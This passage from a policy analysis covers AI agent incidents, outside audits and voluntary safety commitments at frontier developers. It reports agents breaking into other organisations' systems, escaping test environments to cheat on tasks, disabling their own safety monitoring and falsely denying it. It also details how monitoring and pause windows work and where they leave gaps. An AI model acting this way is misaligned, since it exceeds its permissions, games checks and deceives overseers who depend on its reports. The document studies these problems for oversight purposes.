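Six days is a short time for so many agents and messages, and OpenAI had defined the period of the incident as 7 to 13 July. The investigators focused mostly on that week and on the agents' behaviour, rather than on earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says that in the later compromise, five agents ran commands on its research computers on 19 July, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code. An air-accident investigator with legal powers would decide which weeks to examine, and would probably also examine the managers' decisions.

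### Other incidents in 2026

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI might have had some warning of the attack if it had recognised and investigated these cases at the time, although each may have looked minor on its own.

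On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and one falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

OpenAI has also withdrawn a model from internal use after it misbehaved on long tasks. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, so it trained them to remember better. It also built a monitor that watches the whole task and can pause it. Before returning the model to use, the company tested the monitor by replaying some of the earlier internal sessions. The case shows what a developer can do quickly when it finds a problem itself. When the monitor pauses a task, however, the user can tell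 the model to continue if the alarm was false, and may be tempted to do so when a deadline is near.

The breach of an Australian Medicare data portal shows that an affected party may wait months to learn of an incident. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent got into the portal in June and that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". During those three months the government had no reason to check its records for signs of the intrusion or to fix whatever had let the agent in. OpenAI's framework did not require the company to tell the government sooner, because the framework's disclosure rules concern model releases.

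Anthropic disclosed that its agents had breached the systems of three organisations. The Decoder, citing METR, also reported that Anthropic's agents had escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, much as OpenAI's had. Anthropic's policy requires the company to investigate reports that it has broken its own rules, and to inform the board promptly if a report is correct and involves a serious safety risk. The company can then choose whether to tell the public. An agent's intrusion into another organisation's systems does not necessarily violate the policy, which is about catastrophic risk. Laws or contracts may require the company to notify that organisation, but the frameworks themselves set no deadline for doing so.

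### What OpenAI changed

After the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused one form of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the new measures were a response to Astra's hacking ability as well as to the attack.

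OpenAI's new monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to slower AI systems that examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. If the alert is serious, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

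Agents could therefore keep going for an hour after the first flag, and longer in total if the detectors are slow to raise it. An hour is much better than a week, and well under the four hours the agents needed to develop their cheat, but it is still long enough for a large group of agents to do damage.

By November OpenAI had made part of this response faster. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, training now takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Research systems can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An automatic stop suits a clear event such as an internet connection because no one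 has to decide whether to act. Staff still have to judge ambiguous behaviour, and the 35 seconds do not include the time they take to do so.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If costs rose in proportion, monitoring $100 million of such work would cost roughly $20 million more. A company willing to pay that is doing more than writing policies, but it also has a continuing reason to look for savings.

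OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. Ideally these would be "safety cases", evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and was still working on the framework when it published the guidelines in September. If this becomes a firm rule, it will fill an important gap by requiring a safety decision before there is a product to release. OpenAI has also begun hosting outside assessors, including METR.

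### Whether disclosure shows self-regulation working

OpenAI says it published Astra's results and the changes to its research process to be transparent. Its disclosures and Anthropic's support a broader defence of self-regulation, which holds that companies show their own rules have some effect when they publish embarrassing incidents, delay valuable work and invite investigators. The public would know much less about agents' misbehaviour if OpenAI had published only what a statute clearly required.

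Companies that disclose incidents take a risk, since California cited the Hugging Face attack in its lawsuit and the European Commission sent both developers questions. A competitor that disclosed nothing may have had similar incidents without facing a lawsuit or questions. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so OpenAI's 19 cases don't show that its agents are the worst behaved. The number of reported cases depends on how hard a company looks and how much it publishes, as well as on what its agents do.

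But disclosure after the fact is weak evidence that a company controls its agents. In the most serious case the victim raised the alarm, and in the Medicare case the government waited three months. The companies also chose which incidents to describe and in how much detail. Outsiders can learn a good deal from the 19 cases, but they cannot tell from them how many incidents there were in total.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically, and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings. These investigations would cover what led the agents to misbehave and how their training contributed. A log would be more useful if it also recorded near misses, and how long the company took to discover each incident and then to first warn anyone affected. Outsiders could then see whether a company was getting faster at finding its own problems.

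Anthropic concludes in its policy that the best long-term arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers, instead of relying on voluntary rules. These third parties would decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough. Until then, the three companies could modestly improve their rules by adding a fixed deadline for warning any organisation whose systems their agents have entered without permission. The companies would not need to agree on how to measure catastrophic risk, and the organisation could confirm whether the warning came on time.

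## What auditors, certifiers and insurers can check

Most of a firm's promises about internal AI would be harder to check from outside than a deadline for warning the victims of a break-in. Someone independent has to go into the firm to find out whether a developer's monitoring works, or whether a bank really reviews its agents' permissions. The value of that check depends on who appoints and pays the checker, what the checker may see and publish, what standard applies, and what happens after a bad finding.

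### The steps of an outside check

In most industries, firms choose and pay their own checkers. Frontier developers also choose theirs, although philanthropy covers part of the cost. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an unpaid agreement. This removes one source of pressure, but METR still depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access to the next model.

Access limits what a checker can find. In the September evaluation, METR relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. A checker in that position may notice a surprising score, but it can't see what the company's internal agents have done recently.

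Anyone checking a company also needs a standard to check it against. Accountants compare a company's books with rules the company did not write, but an auditor of a frontier developer has mainly the developer's own safety framework. Many of the promises in that framework are too vague to verify.

Publication terms vary a good deal. Anthropic could edit METR's September summary before METR signed off on it. A bad finding about an AI company also has no fixed consequence, whereas a listed company can be delisted if its auditor refuses to approve its accounts. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim about the risks of automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. This was a good result, but METR could not have insisted on it.

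Anthropic improved several of these terms in October. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). The company can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

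*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) had argued a month earlier that METR was not a meaningful check, because it is small, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The October terms deal with publication but not with these objections. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time, or 5,000 for each member of the METR team, so the team has to choose carefully what to look at.

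### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more systematic arrangement, in which auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would audit the whole company, because an accurate audit of one system can miss risks elsewhere in the company. For example, if a developer has a well-guarded public chatbot and also a research version with no filters and access to the training code, an audit of the chatbot alone could miss most of the danger.

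The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees of internal systems | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; the company's statements about training; a few interviews | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
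| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; records of computing power, incidents and decisions; staff in several departments | Problems in systems outside the sample, hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, continuous monitoring, and the right to examine any system or decision | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring or the hardware |
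| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering, checks on the chips themselves, unannounced inspections by separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company says. The auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. An auditor needs AAL-3 to find a hidden training run, because at that level it checks how the company used its computing power. If the chips ran for a million hours and the records cover only 900,000, the auditor asks what the other 100,000 were used for.

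Brundage and colleagues recommend that every frontier developer meet AAL-1 and that the leading ones reach AAL-2 soon. In January, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. METR's team at Anthropic seems to have the kind of access that AAL-2 requires, but not the right to examine anything it chooses.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold in the California and New York laws, a $600,000 audit would cost 0.12% of revenue. Qualified people are scarcer. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred work full-time on outside evaluation of frontier AI safety. Many of the paper's contributors belong to organisations that would carry out or sell audits, so their support for audits is unsurprising. But the paper's levels are useful even to a sceptic, because each comes with a list of what an audit at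 that level cannot detect.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let an outsider examine their internal agents. Participation was voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could have declined.

### Certifying a process and testing a system

Certifiers usually assess a firm's processes. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, a certification body first reads the firm's documents. It then visits and checks a sample of records to see whether staff do what the documents describe. The firm must fix any serious gap before it gets the certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. The firm chooses and pays the certification body, and proposes which parts of the business the certificate will cover.

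A test examines what a system does. A tester could give the retailer's hiring tool 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant took two years off to care for a relative, and count how often the gap lowers the applicant's ranking. A certifier would check that the retailer tests the tool every month, that somebody reads the results, and that the retailer stopped using the tool when it failed a test.

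A firm can pass either check and fail the other. It may document its monthly test well but measure the wrong thing, and a tool that treats carers fairly in March may stop doing so after an April update. The test gives better evidence about harm to applicants, but the process audit stays useful for longer because it covers how the firm will handle the update. Anthropic obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025, and its agents later broke into other organisations' systems. This doesn't mean the certifier made a mistake, because it was not testing the agents.

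### How many sessions an auditor must read

Auditors can't read everything, so they sample. Suppose each of the 10,000 changes the software company's agents make in a day is a separate session, and 1 in 1,000 sessions contains a serious breach, such as an agent changing its own permissions. Ten sessions a day would then contain one.

A session chosen at random is clean with probability 0.999, and *n* such sessions are all clean with probability 0.999^*n*. An auditor who reads 500 sessions finds at least one breach with probability 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. So the auditor will probably find nothing, even though breaches happen every day. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor has to read about 3,000 sessions, since 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. At ten minutes per session, that takes about 500 hours.

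A clean sample is therefore weak evidence. By the rule of thumb used earlier for reactor-years, finding no breaches in 500 sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 500, which would mean 60 breaches a day at this company.

The calculation assumes that the auditor draws sessions at random from complete logs. If the company picks the sessions, no sample is large enough. Sampling whole weeks instead of individual sessions is also risky, because breaches can come in bursts, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. If all of a year's breaches fall in one week, an auditor who reads every session from four random weeks has only a 4 in 52 chance (about 8%) of seeing any of them.

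The auditor must also recognise a breach when they read it. An auditor who recognises only half of the breaches they read has a 78% chance of finding at least one after reading 3,000 sessions, and needs to read about 6,000 to get back to 95%.

Logs can be incomplete even when a company is trying to find its own mistakes. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Anthropic's agents might have reached the internet. The scan found three break-ins, which the company disclosed in July. In August, staff gathering files for METR came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. An outside check can evidently help before the outsiders have read anything, because staff have to gather the evidence for them.

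Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four break-ins and no other incidents as serious. If each break-in had occupied a single transcript, a reviewer sampling at random would have needed to read more than half of the 481 million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

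For very rare breaches, then, an auditor has to test how well the company searches for them rather than take a small sample. The auditor could plant invented breaches among the transcripts, like the wrong orders used to test a human approver, and count how many the filter and the reviewing model catch.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

A log can show that an agent misbehaved, but a developer's risk report has to support the much broader conclusion that catastrophe is unlikely. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR examined Anthropic's case that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to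 veto or redact the review, but removed nothing.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

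The reason for agreement matters more here than the agreement itself, because a model that is safe due to its limited ability to do harm becomes less safe as it improves, and METR's own measurements suggest that models are improving quickly. The same report about a much more capable model would have offered little reassurance. Only a reviewer with the unredacted version could have told the public that the examples of monitoring weighed against the report's conclusion.

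METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its companion study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see what is missing, but they still have to trust METR about the evidence it could not discuss, which makes its independence more important.

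### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for race and gender bias. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). SHRM, an association for human resources staff, quotes the journalist Hilke Schellmann calling the law "absolutely toothless".

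Nobody can tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. The law's drafters narrowed its scope late in the process, and under the city's final rules a tool is covered only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for example because its score outweighs every other factor. The employer makes that assessment, so the retailer could decide that its recruiters' opinions matter more than the tool's ranking, and publish nothing. An applicant who finds no audit on the retailer's website cannot know whether the retailer has no tool, has an exempt one or is breaking the law. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* also connects the low numbers to this discretion, and adds that the researchers often had trouble finding the reports that did exist.

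Employers' discretion may also distort the published results. Nearly all the audits in the study reported selection ratios above 80%, and only ratios below that level are usually treated as a warning sign of discrimination. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may have concluded that the law did not apply to them.

In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. The department had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers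 did not disclose that they used AI, according to the comptroller's statement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department did little proactive enforcement and took in complaints inconsistently. The department agreed to most of the audit's recommendations.

An independent auditor is of little use if the employer decides whether to have an audit. The city could instead require every employer above a certain size to declare which hiring tools it uses and how. It would be easier to prove that an employer made a false declaration than that it interpreted "substantially assists" too narrowly to avoid an audit.

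### Customers' contracts and insurance

Customers and insurers can demand checks before any law requires them. The retailer could require its vendor to supply test results, report incidents within three days and open its records to an auditor. A developer that gives the software company early access to a model could demand logs of how the company uses it and withdraw access immediately if the company refused.

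The terms of a vendor's contract depend on the customer's bargaining power. A small retailer usually has to accept the standard contract, which often caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees. If the retailer pays $40,000 a year and a discrimination claim costs it $2 million, the vendor bears at most 2% of the loss. Rejected applicants are not parties to the contract.

An insurer asks about a firm's controls before it offers cover, and can refuse to pay if the answers were false. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyberattack policy because the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The customer, which had already suffered an attack, agreed to give up the policy. An insurer could likewise seek to cancel a policy if a firm made false promises about its AI agents' permissions. But it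 may not check those promises properly until the firm makes a claim, after the harm has happened.

Many older liability policies do not mention AI, so insurers may owe money for harms they never priced. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. Brundage and colleagues point out that exclusions often need government approval and want governments to decide pending requests quickly. Even a clear refusal to insure can be useful, because a firm that knows it has no cover has a reason to be careful or to buy some.

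Some insurers also sell specialist cover for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover with Lloyd's of London underwriters for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, some of whose staff are Brundage's co-authors, links insurance to audits against its own standard for AI agents. Such insurance could make an ordinary firm pay for weak controls long before a regulator inspects it.

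Insurers can handle ordinary mistakes because these are frequent and mostly unrelated. Suppose 10,000 retailers each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to a faulty agent. If the failures are independent, an insurer covering all the retailers expects to pay $100 million a year, and the bill will nearly always fall between $70 million and $130 million. Now suppose all the retailers use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it causes the same loss at every one of them. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer would have no claims in about 99 years out of 100 and a $10 billion bill in the other. It needs far more capital to cover the same average loss.

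Catastrophic risks are also hard to price because insurers have little data on them. If the annual chance of a $10 billion loss is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is $10 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected cost is $1 million, and insurers have no claims history to show which estimate is right. A developer also has little reason to insure against a loss greater than its total assets, since it could not pay the excess anyway. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help mainly with the operational risks of using AI, and less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Insurance will probably do more to discipline the retailer and the software company than a frontier developer.

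### When the audited firm pays

Credit ratings are a well-known example of the risk in letting firms pay for their own assessments. Until about 1970, investors paid the rating agencies by subscribing to their manuals. Bond issuers then began paying instead, partly because photocopiers had made it hard to charge readers. This worked tolerably well for ordinary company bonds, because an agency had thousands of customers and could risk losing one. Mortgage securities came from a much smaller group of banks, which could take their business to an agency that gave higher ratings. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad assumptions about house prices also contributed to the inflated ratings.

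Frontier AI, like the market in mortgage securities, has few potential clients for outside assessors. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors in other fields often consider it a threat to their independence to get 10% or 15% of their fees from one client. A specialist firm with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some plants at random, pay them from a central fund and have other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the pollution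 limit, and the plants polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it doesn't show how much the change in payment mattered by itself. AI audits could fairly easily include a similar check by having a second auditor reread some of the same sessions.

Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers, including insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the whole industry, but do not choose among them. An insurer wants an accurate audit, but only of the risks its policy covers. It would closely examine an agent that might delete a client's data, and perhaps look less closely at a tool that rejects carers without anyone noticing. A levy would make auditors less dependent on any one developer, but somebody would have to collect it and assign the auditors. Changing who pays would not solve METR's problem, because even an unpaid evaluator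 can lose its access. An auditor also needs a fixed term that the developer cannot cut short after an unwelcome report.

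## How competition and self-interest weaken voluntary commitments

A developer that can end an auditor's access can also abandon its voluntary commitments, and competitive pressure may give it a reason to. This can happen even if every company would prefer that they all keep their commitments.

### Why each firm drops the safeguard

Suppose two developers each decide whether to keep a burdensome safeguard, such as holding a new model back from internal research until outsiders have tested it. Higher numbers are better for the developer.

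| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A drops it | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If developer B keeps the safeguard, developer A gets 4 by dropping it and only 3 by keeping it. If B drops it, A gets 2 by dropping it too and only 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping the safeguard whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop it and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither developer is reckless. These numbers also leave out the public, which may lose far more than either company.

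The result can change if the developers face the same choice every quarter. Suppose A keeps its safeguard until B drops one, then drops its own for good. B gains 1 in the quarter when it drops its safeguard and loses 1 in every later quarter. If B values each quarter at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses are worth *d*/(1 − *d*) in total, which outweighs the gain when *d* is above one half. Most companies that expect to stay in business would meet that condition easily.

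This condition is harder to meet for safeguards on internal use, because A may not notice that B has stopped applying them. If A takes two quarters to find out, *d* has to be above about 0.71. A developer that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead may also care very little about later quarters, since its rival could then do little to retaliate.

Reputation and liability change the payoffs in the table. If lost customers or expected damages lower a developer's payoff from dropping the safeguard by more than 1, that payoff falls from 4 to below 3 when the rival keeps its safeguard, and from 2 to below 1 when the rival drops it. The developer then does better by keeping the safeguard whatever the rival does. But customers can't punish a developer for dropping a safeguard they can't see, so reputation protects the filters on a public chatbot better than the limits on a company's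 own research agents.

The table is also based on the assumption that a developer would rather cheat than cooperate. A developer that feared a disaster in its own laboratories might willingly keep the safeguard as long as its rival did too. It would then need only reliable evidence that the rival was keeping it, which an outside auditor could provide without the threat of a fine.

### What penalty would deter a breach

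To deter a breach, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain from the breach, as in the formula given earlier. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $200 million by skipping a promised round of tests and has a 20% chance of getting caught. The penalty must then exceed $1 billion ($200 million ÷ 0.2).

| Maximum penalty | Largest gain it deters at a 20% chance of detection | Chance of detection needed to deter a $200 million gain |
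|---|---|---|
| California, one violation: $1 million | $200,000 | No chance is high enough |
| EU, 3% of a $1 billion turnover: $30 million | $6 million | No chance is high enough |
| EU, 3% of a $10 billion turnover: $300 million | $60 million | 67% |
| EU, 3% of a $40 billion turnover: $1.2 billion | $240 million | 17% |

Under California's cap, a court would have to count more than 1,000 separate violations for the fine to deter this breach. The EU's fine would be large enough only for a company with a turnover above about $33 billion. If inspectors raised the chance of detection from 20% to 80%, the fine needed to deter the breach would fall to just over $250 million.

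A company risks fines, lost contracts and court orders. But the threat of paying damages does little to deter the worst harms. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that developers will discount liability for a catastrophe that would leave them unable to pay.

Nobody knows the real chance of detection, but California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives some indication. The California Attorney General says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October, the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour. The two counts may use different definitions, but if they are comparable, the public had heard of fewer than a quarter of the incidents, and had heard of those mostly because OpenAI chose to publish them.

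California's law may also discourage companies from making promises, because it makes those promises enforceable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that the law fines a developer for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by spending more on safety, but it is much cheaper to promise less.

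### Anthropic's decision to stop promising a pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed the pause commitment and separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model, for example, is now only a recommendation for the industry.

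Anthropic says it eased its AI safety restrictions mainly because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

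Anthropic had other reasons too. Its thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished. The political climate in Washington had also turned against regulation, and some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

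Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The collective action argument matches the table, in which a company gets 1 if it is the only one to keep its safeguard. But Anthropic's argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none will pause. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

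The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the next version let it lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors lagged, but now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. This change matters because two companies that each wait for the other to go first will both stay at 2.

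Anthropic retained some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their overall safety, again delaying if necessary. These promises make sense for a company in a repeated game, but Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. Outside verification of all the leading developers would make the promises much more useful.

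Critics object mainly to the loss of trust. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, maintains that the company could always revise the policy, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself "to the mast". In the comments, one critic recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees described the policy as binding, and another says that people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replies that few of these complaints specify who promised what to whom.

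Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks it was better for Anthropic to announce the change to its policy than to break its promise quietly later, but expects the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. A promise that a company can rewrite whenever it likes still has some force because rewriting it is embarrassing, but the embarrassment was evidently not enough to prevent this change. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

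Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's change at first but later viewed it more favourably. The company did not lower any existing safeguard, and its new Risk Reports cover some internal models. Williams and Freund still ask why it did not commit unconditionally to less demanding measures, such as keeping a minimum number of staff on its safety goals or requiring board approval before deploying its most capable models. This is the most persuasive criticism, because competitive pressure explains why a company would not pause for months, but not why it would not promise a board vote.

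### Studies of compliance

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They gave a company a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

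The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but with 11 zeros and no score above 66.7%, it cannot be higher than 20.8%.)

A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. For most of them, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep security information private. Some scores are also too high. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them make no models that generate either, so they met most of the requirements automatically.

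The pattern still fits the companies' incentives. Every company reported what its models could do, which helps to sell them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored an average of 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, but the members are also among the largest developers and had more staff to write the documents that earned points. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

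The promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 are more relevant to internal use because they cover development as well as release. Signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. This commitment makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful, so Anthropic's new policy fits it poorly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that eight of the 20 signatories had not published a safety framework, including all three Chinese companies. Publishing a framework takes little effort and is easy to check, so failing to do it is a worse sign than failing to meet a demanding technical standard.

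Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this combined best practice was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. Technical uncertainty cannot explain why so many companies had not promised to appoint a risk officer or involve internal auditors, because neither step requires a scientific breakthrough. However, the scores measure only what companies wrote, and some companies may do more than they have promised.

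Several frameworks measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues warn that this practice could weaken standards across the industry. If two developers took turns releasing models, and each allowed its new model to pose 10% more risk than the other's latest, the risk after ten releases would be about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1^10), although each company could truthfully say that it had added only a little each time.

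The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies, using public evidence and a survey. For safety frameworks, the highest grade was a B−, and two companies received an F. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use instead of afterwards.

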